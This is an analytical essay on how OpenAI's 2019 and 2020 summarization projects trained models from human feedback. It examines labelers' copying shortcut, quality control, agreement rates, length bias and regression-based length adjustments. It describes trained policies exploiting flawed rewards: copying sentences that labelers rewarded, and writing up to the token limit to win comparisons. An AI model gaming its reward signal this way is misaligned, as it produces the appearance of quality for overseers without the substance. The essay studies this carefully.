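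It is also unclear how poor the researchers thought the policy's summaries were. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues described them as "fairly low-quality according to the researchers", but OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a web page on the same project, says labelers often gave high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average.

The agreement figures are better evidence that labelers and researchers had different standards. On TL;DR, two researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, two labelers 46%, and a researcher and a labeler 38%. On a scale where chance (25%) is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, these rates become 0.48, 0.28 and 0.17. (As with sentiment, these figures follow the appendix. The main text gives the 46% to researchers with labelers.)

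The margins of error are 5 points for the two rates that involve researchers (61% and 38%) and 2 points for pairs of labelers (46%). The gap between 61% and 38% is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between 46% and 38% would suggest that labelers shared a standard, but it is less certain.

All of these test questions used summaries from the starting model, which copied only 4% of its sentences on TL;DR, so most sets of four probably contained little copying. The low agreement suggests that labelers and researchers disagreed about more than copying, or that many labelers chose with little care when the shortcut was unavailable.

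### How the habit escaped quality control

Scale AI, which supplied the labelers, had a system for removing bad ones. A small group of trusted labelers first learned the task and answered many questions. Scale kept the questions on which several of them agreed and mixed these benchmarks in with the real work. Freelance labelers who did badly on the benchmarks lost access to the task.

This system could miss the copying shortcut because the benchmarks used summaries from the starting model. Copied summaries were likely to be among the few accurate ones, so a labeler who only looked for copying could often have given the approved answer. If the trusted labelers also used the shortcut, the benchmarks would have favored labelers who did the same.

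The benchmarks also became less relevant as training went on. Ziegler and colleagues note that the benchmark questions were indistinguishable from real ones only at the start. Later, the policy's summaries looked quite different from the starting model's, so a labeler could have told which questions were tests. Even if no labeler tried to, the benchmarks tested choices among paraphrases, while labelers were mostly choosing among copies.

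The half-hour turnaround for labels also made quality control harder, because some of a poor labeler's choices might already have gone into the reward model by the time Scale identified that person. The researchers regularly judged summaries themselves to check on the models, but they still failed to detect and penalize the copying shortcut. They blame the online setup for this failure.

The researchers' experiments cannot confirm that diagnosis. They had expected online collection to be essential, so they required the same fast turnaround for the offline labels. Labelers therefore saw different summaries for the offline and online policies, but there was equally little time to check their work.

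### An unexamined difference in length

Length may also have helped the policy beat the references, although Ziegler and colleagues do not discuss this. The models' summaries had to be 55 to 75 tokens long (roughly 40 to 60 words), but the paper mentions no minimum length for the references.

The Reddit references were much shorter. They average 28 words across the whole dataset, according to Hugging Face, and 26 in the test set of a 2019 summarization contest, according to slides by Webis (2019), the research group behind the dataset. The medians are lower, at 15 words for summaries of comments and 22 for summaries of top-level posts, according to Völske and colleagues. In the three Reddit examples in the 2019 paper, the references have 7, 20 and 35 words, and the policy's summaries have 54, 56 and 62.

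A typical Reddit reference was at most about half as long as the summary it was compared with. Labelers were supposed to reward summaries that stated the important points, and a longer summary can state more of them. The extra length may explain some of the policy's 96% win rate.

News references averaged 56 tokens, about as long as the policy's summaries. Stiennon and colleagues measured an average of 314 characters for the references, and the policy's summary of the Solar Impulse story has 286. The policy and lead-3 both beat the references less often on news (CNN/DM) than on Reddit (TL;DR). The policy's odds of winning fall from 24 to 1 on Reddit to about 5 to 1 on news, and lead-3's fall from 32 to 1 to 8 to 1.

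A length effect would produce this pattern, but so would Reddit users writing sloppier summaries than news editors. The comparison between datasets therefore cannot show how much length contributed. The news results show that length was not the main cause, because labelers still preferred copied text by a wide margin when the average lengths were similar. Comparing the policy only with references of 55 to 75 tokens would have isolated the effect of length in the Reddit data, but the paper contains no such test.

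The same doubt may apply to the supervised baseline. The paper's appendix gives its summary of the post about the television series as "10/10 would watch again". The length rule should have kept labelers from seeing a summary this short, so either the rule was not applied to the printed samples or the evaluation did not apply it to every model. If labelers did see such summaries, length also contributed to the policy's 97% win rate over the baseline.

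### What the researchers proposed

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that label quality had been the limiting factor, and they planned to switch to the batched collection that Stiennon and colleagues later used. Labels could then take much longer to come back, which would leave time to check them before they affected training. The researchers could also debug the reward model separately.

More time helps only if somebody recognizes the problem, and a choice between two summaries gives little information about how the labeler made it. If one summary misses a point and the other has a clumsy sentence, for example, honest people will weigh those faults differently, so it is hard to tell a careless labeler from one with different priorities. Collecting more labels and averaging them would reduce random disagreement, but it would not remove a shortcut that most labelers shared.

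The researchers therefore suggested asking less ambiguous questions. A labeler could describe what is wrong with a summary or propose a correction, instead of choosing between summaries. Two labelers may disagree about which fault matters most but still agree that each fault is real, which makes their work easier to check.

Labelers would also have found it harder to answer a question about faults by looking for copied sentences. To name a problem with the television summary, a labeler would have had to read far enough into the post to find the complaint about the last season. But labelers would still have had no reason to report copying itself as a fault unless the instructions said that summaries should use new words.

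## What changed when labelers were closely supervised in 2020

The 2019 researchers blamed poor labels for the copying, so in 2020 Stiennon and colleagues put great effort into getting better ones. They trained labelers to apply the researchers' own standard and kept checking that they did. The new labelers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, and the trained policies did not become copiers. On news articles, however, labelers still rated the first three sentences above the reference summaries. This time the researchers looked into the reasons and mostly agreed with the labelers.

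### The labeling process

OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling services, Scale and Lionbridge. It paid them by the hour, so they had less to gain from rushing. The process had six steps, which became stricter as the project went on.

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the disagreements and then wrote instructions for a larger group.
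2. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only labelers who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers stayed on.
3. In the real work, a labeler first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean.
4. The labeler then compared the summaries, using a 9-point scale to show which was better and how confident they were.
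5. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. The team used these to measure agreement between labelers and to show them cases where they had disagreed.
6. The researchers occasionally answered questions too, to compare each labeler's choices with their own. They kept good labelers throughout the project and fired the weakest.

Labelers could also ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and discuss disagreements with the researchers in one-on-one video calls.

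The written interpretations in step 3 were meant to expose ambiguities that labelers might miss once they had read the post. They may also have made the copying shortcut less convenient, because labelers had to interpret each summary before they could compare it with the post. The researchers did not test this step separately.

The instructions listed six qualities, with more weight on those near the top: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. The published excerpt does not list copying as a fault, and a copied sentence automatically meets its requirement that the summary match the post's style. But essence came first, and a few sentences lifted from a post seldom represent the whole of it, so labelers could come to rate copied summaries lower without any rule against copying.

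To check whether the labelers' standards drifted, the team also included some comparisons between the supervised baseline's summaries and the references in most batches. Each side's win rate stayed roughly constant over the project.

The process was expensive, with the training labels taking thousands of hours of labelers' time. The team usually collected only one label per comparison, preferring to spend the money on more comparisons. But in a subset with enough repeated labels, taking the most common choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

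### Agreement with the researchers

The researchers measured agreement on pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline, where they had the most judgments of their own. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% ± 2% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% ± 4% of the time. The margins are standard errors, so the four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

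These figures aren't directly comparable with the much lower one from 2019, when a researcher and a labeler picked the same Reddit summary only 38% of the time. The 2019 questions had four options and the 2020 questions had two, so people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time in 2019 and 50% in 2020.

Rescaling the 2019 and 2020 agreement figures so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1 does not make them fully comparable. Suppose two people rank four summaries in the same order, except that they swap the top two. They disagree about which summary is best but agree on five of the six possible pairs, or 83%. The 2020 figures also leave out comparisons where either person expressed indifference, while labelers in 2019 always had to pick a summary.

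Comparing rates within each project is safer. In 2019, agreement between researchers and labelers on Reddit summaries was 23 points lower than agreement among researchers, but in 2020 it was four points higher. The 2019 labelers agreed with each other more often (46%) than with the researchers (38%). On the 2020 baseline's summaries, labelers agreed with the researchers more often (78%, which is the 77% figure above calculated slightly differently) than with each other (69%). The summaries and the people differed between the projects, but this reversal is good evidence that the 2020 labelers had learned the researchers' standard.

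Even closely supervised labelers were inconsistent when they compared summaries of similar quality, which are harder to judge. The researchers estimated that labelers agreed with them 73% of the time across the whole training set. Labelers agreed with each other 71% ± 3% of the time when both summaries came from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised baseline, but only 60% ± 6% of the time when both came from the final policy of the same size.

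The team also tried leaving out labelers with poor agreement rates and, separately, dropping low-confidence choices. Neither improved the reward model, and dropping the low-confidence choices made it worse, evidently because those labels still contained useful information.

Stiennon and colleagues define the task as writing the best possible summaries "according to our judgments", so labelers' high agreement with the researchers shows only that they applied the researchers' standard. If the researchers had a bias, training labelers to agree with them would have passed it on.

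### What happened to copying

The 2019 team had measured copying by counting whole copied sentences, but the 2020 team compared pairs of neighboring words. They found the longest series of pairs in the summary that also appears in the source in the same order, then divided its length by the number of pairs in the summary. For example, if the source is "my dog ate my homework last night" and the summary is "my dog ate the homework", two of the summary's four pairs match, so the overlap is 50%.

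A summary can therefore have a high overlap without containing any copied sentences, and these percentages are not comparable with the 2019 copying rates. They do show how training changed the 2020 models. The news columns below are for the same Reddit-trained models on CNN/DM articles.

| Model | Reddit, 1.3B | Reddit, 6.7B | News, 1.3B | News, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with no summarization training | 66.7% | 61.4% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
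| Supervised baseline | 49.0% | 48.9% | 59.5% | 56.9% |
| Policy trained on feedback | 53.3% | 46.0% | 64.8% | 51.2% |

Training on feedback made the smaller model copy somewhat more and the larger one somewhat less, on both datasets. There was only one final policy of each size, so it is unclear whether model size or chance variation between training runs caused the difference. Neither change resembles the one in 2019, when training raised the share of copied sentences in Reddit summaries from 4% to 71%.

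The researchers also tested how well the shortcut predicted labelers' choices between two summaries from the same model. Labelers chose the summary with more overlap 58% of the time for the smaller supervised baseline, 56% for the larger one and 53% for the larger trained policy. For news summaries from a model trained on CNN/DM, they chose it 50% of the time, no better than chance.

Even the 58% is weak evidence of a shortcut, because the same rule matched the researchers' own choices 62% ± 4% of the time. This is probably because the summary that stays closer to the post tends to be more accurate when a model often paraphrases badly, and not because the researchers favored copying itself.

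In one pair of summaries, labelers had to choose between accuracy and coverage. In the post, a woman planning her wedding is anxious about shopping for dresses without her mother and has trouble organizing her bridesmaids. One summary covers both problems but wrongly states that she doubts whether to try on dresses at all. The other accurately repeats her worry about becoming a "blubbering baby" and offending her future mother-in-law, but leaves out most of the post. Someone looking for copied phrases would choose the second summary. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. The researchers selected this example because it was difficult, so the vote is not typical, but it shows that several labelers accepted some inaccuracy in exchange for a fuller account.

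Summaries made only of copied text now did poorly on Reddit posts. For three posts, the researchers published ratings on a 1-to-7 scale for the reference, the post's title and the post's first two sentences (lead-2). Each cell gives the overall score, followed by accuracy and coverage.

| Post | Reference | Title | Lead-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed work schedule | 6 (7, 6) | 2 (7, 3) | 3 (7, 4) |
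| An uncertain new relationship | 6 (4, 7) | 2 (7, 2) | 1 (7, 1) |
| A boyfriend who plays too many games | 7 (7, 7) | 6 (7, 6) | 2 (7, 1) |

Every copied summary got full marks for accuracy, but only one had an overall score above 3. In the second row, the labelers found a substantial error in the reference but still scored it five points higher than a perfectly accurate opening. Labelers who rewarded copying as a sign of accuracy would not have given these ratings. In the third row, the title scores well because it happens to state the whole problem.

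### What else had changed

Better labeling may not be the main reason the 2020 policies copied less, because the two projects differed in several other ways. The most important difference is probably that every final policy in 2020 started from a supervised baseline. The combined model that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019 also started from one, and it copied far less than their main policy even though it learned from labelers who favored copying. The 2020 policies might therefore have copied little even with the old labels.

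The 2020 models were also larger, and labelers compared two summaries at a time instead of four. The comparisons came from a wider mix of sources. The summaries were shorter, with a limit of 48 tokens. That leaves room for only a sentence or two from a typical post, so copying whole sentences would often have left out too much. The team also gave the value function its own network, which raised the rewards that policies reached in a direct test.

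One NeurIPS reviewer of the 2020 paper asked whether the team had tested its claim that offline collection was better than online. Another objected that a close relationship with labelers "cannot be a good contribution", though this reviewer later raised the paper's score from 2 to 6 and admitted underestimating it. The published paper has no experiment that varies only the labeling. The team could have run one by training the same starting model on two sets of labels for the same summaries, one from closely supervised labelers and one from labelers working under the 2019 system.

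The labelers' judgments are better evidence of the new process's effect than the policies' behavior is. A policy might copy less because it started from a different model, but that would not explain why labelers gave low ratings to the opening sentences of a Reddit post. Those ratings suggest that the labelers' standard had changed, though they do not show which of the six steps changed it.

### Why lead-3 still beat the news references

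On CNN/DM, labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7 instead of comparing them. They gave lead-3 an average of 6.23 and the reference summaries 5.54. Even carefully trained labelers showed the preference for lead-3 that had worried the 2019 team.

Because the reference summaries for news articles began as bullet points, the researchers told labelers to put less emphasis on how smoothly the sentences ran together when judging news summaries.

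Length was one possible explanation. Lead-3 averaged 475 characters and the references 314, so lead-3 was about 50% longer and had more room to cover the story. To adjust for this, Stiennon and colleagues used a linear regression to estimate how much ratings rose with length. For lead-3, the estimate was 0.34 points per 100 characters. Removing the extra 161 characters gives

$$6.23 - \frac{475 - 314}{100} \times 0.34 = 6.23 - 0.55 = 5.68$$

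On this estimate, lead-3 would still be ahead at equal length, but by 0.14 points instead of 0.69, so length would explain about four fifths of the gap.

However, the result depends on which slope is used. Among the references, ratings rose by only 0.14 points per 100 characters. With that slope, the adjusted score is

$$6.23 - 1.61 \times 0.14 = 6.23 - 0.23 = 6.00$$

Lead-3 would then be 0.46 points ahead, and length would explain only a third of the gap. The first calculation estimates how lead-3 would do if it were shorter, while the second in effect estimates how the references would do if they were longer.

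Neither slope isolates the effect of length, because both come from comparing summaries of different articles. An article with a long first three sentences may have an unusually informative opening, and shortening those sentences would not have the same effect as choosing an article with a shorter opening. The adjustment also extends toward the edge of the data, since 314 characters is about 1.4 standard deviations below lead-3's average length.

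The same evaluation included T5, a Google language model trained on the CNN/DM references. Comparing T5 with the references avoids most of this difficulty because its summaries averaged 316 characters, almost exactly the length of the references. Labelers gave it 5.92, which was 0.38 points more than the references. Its summaries also overlapped much more with the articles, at 69% against 37% for the references. So labelers preferred a system that copied heavily, even when length gave it no advantage on average.

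The researchers then read a sample of 143 of the labelers' judgments to see whether they were mistakes. Labelers had rated lead-3 at least 3 points above the reference in 20 of these cases, and the reference at least 3 points above lead-3 in only 7. Excluding the 20 cases would raise the references' relative score by about 0.5 points, which is most of the original gap. That figure somewhat overstates the importance of the 20 cases, because it excludes extreme results on one side only. If the gap in the sample was the same as in the full evaluation, also excluding the 7 opposite cases would reduce the gain by about 0.2 points or more.

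The researchers found that the labelers' written explanations for their ratings made sense. Of the 20 references that lost badly, 13 omitted a key point of the article and 10 added information that was not in it, so at least three did both. News sites often write highlights for people who have already seen the headline, but the dataset does not include headlines, so a highlight may leave out the main event.

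Under the rating instructions, a summary with even one small detail that was not in the source could score at most 5 for accuracy. The instructions' example of a 4 was a summary with a substantial addition. Labelers could not tell whether the editor knew the added detail from elsewhere.

The researchers concluded that the labelers had been reasonable in these cases and that treating the highlights as reference summaries was "potentially problematic". This check is limited because the researchers knew which results they were trying to explain and reported reasons only for the most lopsided cases. Labelers may still have had a mild preference for copied text in the other 123. But most of the large losses, which a careless shortcut might have produced, had good explanations.

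The result also raised doubts about the dataset. A model that imitated the references perfectly would score no higher than they did, and therefore lower than lead-3's three copied sentences. One reviewer asked whether lead-3's success meant the trained models were ineffective on news or the dataset had "systematic issues".

### Later findings on news references

Later work supports the second explanation. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to rate summaries of 100 CNN/DM articles. Three workers judged whether each summary was faithful to the article, yes or no, and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

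| Summaries | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM references | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| Pegasus, trained on the references | 0.97 | 3.93 | 4.38 |
| GPT-3 trained to follow instructions (175B), no examples | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |

The references had lower coherence scores than 15 of the 18 model setups. The three setups that scored lower were versions of GPT-3 with no instruction training that had seen no example summaries. Even Pegasus, a summarizer trained on CNN/DM references, scored higher than the references on all three measures. These raters had no connection with OpenAI's labelers, so the low ratings were not limited to people the 2020 team had trained.

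The reference for an article about an expensive handbag is one example of the coherence problem. It begins with a "rare tote" and names the maker, Hermes, only in its last sentence. A reader who has seen the website's headline and photographs would probably follow it, but someone who sees only the reference has to work out how the sentences are related.

Other researchers also found that better references changed the comparison. In *Element-aware Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023), raters compared several kinds of summary with carefully rewritten human ones. GPT-3's summaries did better than the datasets' original references on almost every measure but were not as good as the rewritten ones. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) scores models against summaries written by larger models instead of the original references.

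Studies differ on how human summaries compare with those of stronger models. In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023), raters preferred language models' summaries to human-written ones on every task. For single news articles, the human summaries had 13 sentences with unsupported content and GPT-4's had 8, a small difference. For summaries that each covered several articles, the counts were 62 and 5.

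Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, reached the opposite conclusion with five datasets that do not include CNN/DM. Human raters ranked the reference summaries above those of five leading models, with win rates from 66% to 90%. The references scored higher for information and faithfulness, though two of the models wrote more coherently. They argue that earlier studies favored models by asking for a single overall preference, which can reward fluent writing. This cannot fully explain the disagreement, because their own raters also preferred the human summaries overall. Differences in reference quality probably matter too.

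Their study is also relevant to the ten CNN/DM references that added facts. Liu and colleagues argue that checking a summary only against its source treats useful background knowledge as an error, and that human writers add such background more often than models do. On their science news dataset, the human summaries scored below the models' average when checked against the source alone, but their scores recovered when the researchers checked claims against outside sources. Some of the facts added in the CNN/DM references may likewise have been true. The labelers were still right to mark those references down under their instructions, but the references may have been more accurate than their ratings suggest.

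### Telling a shortcut from a preference

The 2019 team suspected a shortcut partly because labelers preferred copied text to human-written summaries. The 2020 results weaken that argument for news, because closely supervised labelers had the same preference, gave sensible reasons for their strongest choices, and convinced the researchers who checked them. Some labelers in 2019 may have chosen lead-3 for equally good reasons, while others may only have looked for sentences that matched the article. Both groups would have made the same choices, so a win rate alone cannot distinguish them.

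The evidence that labelers took a shortcut is stronger on Reddit. In 2019, labelers chose lead-3 over the references 97% of the time, but in 2020 they rated copied openings as poor summaries. The comparison is imperfect because the 2020 team had removed very short references and used the first two sentences of a post instead of three. Still, the examples show that careful labelers objected to openings that were completely accurate but left out the question the writer wanted answered. Labelers who read for content in 2019 should have noticed this too.

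A consistent preference for copied text may also be a matter of taste. Zhang and colleagues hired freelance writers to write summaries and compared them with those of the best model in their study, which copied much more from the articles. Raters judged the two about equally good on average, but some consistently preferred the model's summaries and others the freelancers'.

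## How strongly labelers favored longer summaries, and how length was controlled

The 2020 labelers tended to choose longer summaries, though they did not reward copied openings on Reddit posts. OpenAI reports that the policies adapted to this preference by writing close to the 48-token limit. The reference summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, so the policies' summaries were longer on average, and the extra length may explain some of their wins. The researchers measured the preference, limited its influence before training, and estimated after training how much of their result it explained.

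### How often the longer summary won

Win rates between different systems cannot isolate the effect of length, because one system may write summaries that are both longer and more accurate.

Stiennon and colleagues avoided this problem, as they did when testing for copying, by looking at pairs of summaries from the same model, sampled at the same temperature (a setting for how random the model's word choices are). Neither summary in a pair comes from a larger or better-trained model, so if labelers prefer the longer one more often, the reason must be its length or something that varies with length in that model's output. The table shows how often the rule "pick the longer summary" matched a labeler's choice, and how often a second labeler's choice did.

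| Source of both summaries | Rule matched labeler | Second labeler matched |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline, 1.3B, Reddit | 54.4% ± 1.3 | 68.6% ± 1.7 |
| Supervised baseline, 6.7B, Reddit | 56.9% ± 0.6 | 70.8% ± 2.6 |
| Trained policy, 6.7B, Reddit | 55.8% ± 2.2 | 60.4% ± 5.9 |
| Supervised model trained on CNN/DM, 6.7B, news | 62.4% ± 1.4 | 66.9% ± 4.3 |

On Reddit, labelers weakly preferred longer summaries, choosing them 57% of the time, or at odds of 1.3 to 1. Another labeler's choice predicted a labeler's choice much better than length did, at least for the baselines. On news, length predicted a labeler's choice almost as well as another labeler's choice did. News summaries also varied more in length, which probably made length a better predictor.

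The researchers may have had the same preference. On the small baseline's summaries, the rule matched their choices 55.5% of the time, about as often as it matched the labelers' choices, although the margin of error is 4 points.

These rates understate how strongly labelers responded to large length differences, because the rule treats summaries of 40 and 41 tokens the same as summaries of 25 and 45, even though a labeler who barely notices one extra token may care about twenty.

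In the comparisons OpenAI released, the chosen summaries also tended to be longer. Huang and colleagues found a median of 32 tokens for the chosen summaries and 30 for the rejected ones, with some summaries as long as 169. They used a different tokenizer, under which the 48-token limit becomes 53. In many pairs, the two summaries came from different systems, so the two-token gap mixes the effect of length with other differences.

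### What the extra words contained

The instructions gave labelers some reason to prefer longer summaries. Conciseness ranked fifth of six qualities, and the most important one, essence, is easier to achieve with more words.

Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. No scale measured conciseness. Summaries lost coverage points for leaving out important information but not for including unimportant details. The trained policies beat the supervised baselines on all four scales, with the largest gain in coverage. Models with high coverage scores tended to have high overall scores. Labelers gave the 6.7B policy's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the references and 20% for the supervised baseline of the same size.

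In one published example, a 20-year-old man wants advice about his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach the next day. The 21-word reference summary describes a "first date after 3 years in a relationship", which is a little misleading because he had a girlfriend for three years but they never went on dates. The supervised baseline's summary was longer, at 25 words, but left out that this was his first date.

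The policy's summary has 28 words. It includes the first date, the cycling, the request for tips and the man's nerves, and ends with "Thanks!" Most of its extra length is information, but "Thanks!" adds to the token count in the same way without informing the reader.

The 48-token limit restrained this tendency. Huang and colleagues noticed that summaries from OpenAI's released policy always ended before the limit. They suspect the code, like the 2019 code, gave a fixed score of −1, below the references' average of 0, to any summary that did not end in time. Under such a rule, a policy could raise its score by adding content up to the limit but would lower it by running past the limit.

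Huang and colleagues also warn that software can make summaries too long for reasons unrelated to labelers. Programs often add padding after short texts, and many use the end-of-text marker as padding. Training ignores padding, so the model never learns to produce the marker and often keeps writing.

### Choosing references of similar length

The researchers first controlled length before training, by keeping only posts whose reference summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. This filter, together with smaller ones for profanity and for summaries that began with words such as "Edit", removed more than half of the 287,790 posts that had passed their other checks.

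The filter meant that the policy's summary could be at most about twice as long as the reference it was compared with, whereas a 48-token summary could otherwise have faced a five-token reference. The filter also made the references harder to beat, because the researchers had found that summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor. They later scored the removed summaries with their reward model, and the scores were more than 0.5 points lower on average, equivalent to dividing the odds of winning a comparison by about 1.6. This check is not fully independent, because the reward model also tended to give longer summaries higher scores.

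The researchers also needed the lengths to overlap so that they could adjust for length. Suppose every policy summary had 48 tokens, every reference had 24, and the policy won 70% of the time. Either a large difference in quality with no effect of length or equal quality with a strong effect of length could explain those results. Comparisons in which the reference is at least as long as the policy's summary help to separate the two explanations.

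### The regression on length

After collecting the comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Its inputs were the identities of the two systems and the logarithm of the ratio of their summaries' lengths. Written out, the prediction is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(a_A - a_B + b \log \frac{\text{len}_A}{\text{len}_B}\right)$$

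Here σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss. Each system has a strength, $a_A$ or $a_B$, and $b$ measures how much labelers favored length. If both summaries come from the same system, as in the comparisons within one model, the strengths cancel and only the length term remains.

Because the length term is the logarithm of a ratio, swapping A and B changes only its sign, so the two predicted probabilities add up to 1. The ratio also makes ten extra tokens count for more beside a 24-token summary than beside a 40-token one.

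To estimate the preference at equal lengths, the researchers set the length ratio to 1. Its logarithm is then 0, so the length term disappears and the length-controlled preference is $\sigma(a_A - a_B)$.

The following example is only illustrative. It uses the reported win rates for the 6.7B policy against the references, 70% before the adjustment and 65% after it, but assumes that the policy's summaries were always 20% longer. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which gives 0.85 for 70% and 0.62 for 65%. The length term must supply the difference:

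$$b \log 1.2 = 0.85 - 0.62 = 0.23, \qquad b = \frac{0.23}{0.18} \approx 1.25$$

With this value of $b$, if two systems were equally strong but one wrote summaries 20% longer, the longer summaries would win 56% of the time. They would win 70% of the time if they were twice as long, but only 51.5% if they were 5% longer. The value of $b$ depends heavily on the assumed length difference. It would be 2.4 if the policy's summaries were assumed to be 10% longer, and about 0.7 if they were assumed to be 40% longer.

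### How much of the result was length

Controlling for length reduced labelers' preference for the policies over the reference summaries by about 5 percentage points. The 6.7B policy still won about 65% of the time. The 1.3B policy had won 61% of the time before the adjustment, so it would still have led afterward, at roughly 56%.

Length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7B policy and the supervised baseline of the same size. Controlling for length lowered the policy's win rate by five points, which would be a third of a 15-point gap. The real gap was probably wider, since even a larger supervised model won only 43% of its comparisons with the references. If so, the adjustment must also have raised the baseline's win rate, as it would if the baseline's summaries were shorter than the references.

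In a plot of quality against summary length, the 6.7B policy also beat both the baseline and the references at every length. This check is useful because it does not assume that length has the same effect everywhere. Together with the regression, it makes it unlikely that the policy won only by writing longer summaries.

Later work with the Reddit data has often used a language model in place of labelers. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare their policies' summaries with the references, and also plotted the win rate against the log ratio of lengths. When they added an optional step that rescales the rewards in each training batch, the policies wrote shorter summaries and GPT-3.5 chose them less often. GPT-3.5 may have favored longer summaries, or the rescaling may have made the summaries worse in other ways.

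*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) still uses this task, with summaries capped at 50 tokens and judged by GPT-4. A cap prevents very long summaries, but a policy can still gain an advantage by writing up to the limit.

### Adjusting the news ratings

The regression on length ratios was less suitable for news because the Reddit-trained policies wrote summaries about half as long as those of models trained on CNN/DM, so their lengths rarely overlapped. Stiennon and colleagues instead applied a linear regression to labelers' separate ratings of each summary.

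The table gives the average length in characters, with the standard deviation in brackets, and the average rating from 1 to 7. The slope is the increase in rating for every 100 extra characters. The last column uses each system's own slope to estimate its rating at the references' length of 314 characters, as the researchers did for lead-3.

| System | Length | Rating | Slope | Rating at 314 characters |
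|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summarization training, 1.3B | 141 (41) | 4.11 | 0.63 | 5.20 |
| No summarization training, 6.7B | 142 (36) | 4.60 | 0.30 | 5.12 |
| Supervised on Reddit, 1.3B | 138 (34) | 4.26 | 0.68 | 5.46 |
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7B | 127 (31) | 4.41 | 0.38 | 5.12 |
| Trained policy, 1.3B | 166 (30) | 4.86 | 1.28 | 6.75 |
| Trained policy, 6.7B | 175 (30) | 5.25 | 0.87 | 6.46 |
| Supervised on CNN/DM, 6.7B | 300 (103) | 5.40 | 0.37 | 5.45 |
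| T5 | 316 (95) | 5.92 | 0.30 | 5.91 |
| References | 314 (119) | 5.54 | 0.14 | 5.54 |
| Lead-3 | 475 (114) | 6.23 | 0.34 | 5.68 |

The slopes differ by a factor of nine, from 0.14 for the references to 1.28 for the small policy. It is hard to believe that the small policy is the best summarizer, ahead of even the larger policy, as the last column implies. The calculation nearly doubles the length of the small policy's summaries, to almost five standard deviations above their average. Extending the larger policy's slope to lead-3's length would give a rating of 7.9 on a scale with a maximum of 7.

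A curve would probably fit better than a straight line. The first hundred characters of a news summary can hold the main event, while later ones add smaller details, so the benefit of extra length should shrink. In the table, the systems with longer summaries have fairly low slopes, but so do some with shorter summaries.

OpenAI says that the 6.7B policy's news summaries rate higher than the references after adjusting for length. This holds if the adjustment uses the policy's own slope of rating against length, which raises the policy's rating to 6.46, compared with 5.54 for the references. Using the references' slope would raise the policy's rating only to 5.44, slightly below the references.

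The models' own summaries provide stronger evidence. Stiennon and colleagues found that the 6.7B policy nearly matched T5 at similar lengths, although this comparison relies on T5's shorter summaries and the policy's longer ones. Even without adjusting for length, the policy came within 0.15 points of the 6.7B model trained on news, and the policy's summaries were only a little over half as long.

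### Confounder or part of quality

Both adjustments treat length as a confounder, although length may also be part of a summary's quality. If training taught a policy to include more of a post's important points, length was a mediator, a step through which a cause has its effect. Adjusting for a mediator removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure.

Longer summaries can contain more information. *LenAtten* (2021) describes a component that makes a summarizer write to a chosen length. Human raters scored its summaries higher for completeness and correctness when the target length was raised, so at least some of the added words were informative. The 2020 policies' large gain in coverage is also consistent with extra length adding information.

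There is also evidence that people like longer summaries for reasons unrelated to coverage. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, asked crowd workers to rate 12 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DM articles. In one task, the workers did not see the articles, so they could not check whether a summary covered the important points. The systems' average ratings still correlated at 0.83 with their average summary length, compared with 0.88 when workers could read the articles.

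Ratings made with and without the article had a correlation of 0.93, so workers who could read the article may have relied largely on their general impression of the summary. In a smaller group of four workers, a person's own rating without the article predicted their rating with it better than other people's ratings of the same summary did.

These are correlations among only 12 systems, and the systems that wrote longer summaries may also have written better prose. Length did not fully explain the ratings, since GPT-3 and a smaller model called BART both averaged 69.5 words, but workers who read the articles rated GPT-3 higher, 3.76 to 3.52. The raters were also crowd workers, not OpenAI's closely supervised labelers. Still, the results make it hard to assume that people who prefer longer summaries always prefer them for their coverage.

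The 2020 win rates probably combine both effects. The unadjusted 70% better predicts which of the two existing summaries these labelers would choose, while the adjusted 65% is more relevant when space is fixed. If much of the extra length was useful, 65% understates the policy's improvement.

### Other limits of the adjustment

The Reddit regression uses one value of $b$ for every system, but labelers may value extra length more in some systems' summaries than in others'. If they reward it strongly in the policy's summaries, because it adds facts, and hardly at all in a weak baseline's, an average value of $b$ would be too low for the policy and too high for the baseline. The news slopes suggest that such differences can be large, though these slopes are uncertain and come from a different task.

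The Reddit method has one advantage over the news method, which is that it always compares two summaries of the same post. If a complicated post needs a long summary, that affects both summaries, while the news slopes compare summaries of different articles.

Neither method changes the policy, so the 6.7B policy still wrote summaries near the length limit after the adjustment. The 65% figure is a prediction about shorter summaries that labelers did not see. The policy might do better than predicted if it shortened its summaries by cutting words like "Thanks!", or worse if it cut the writer's question.

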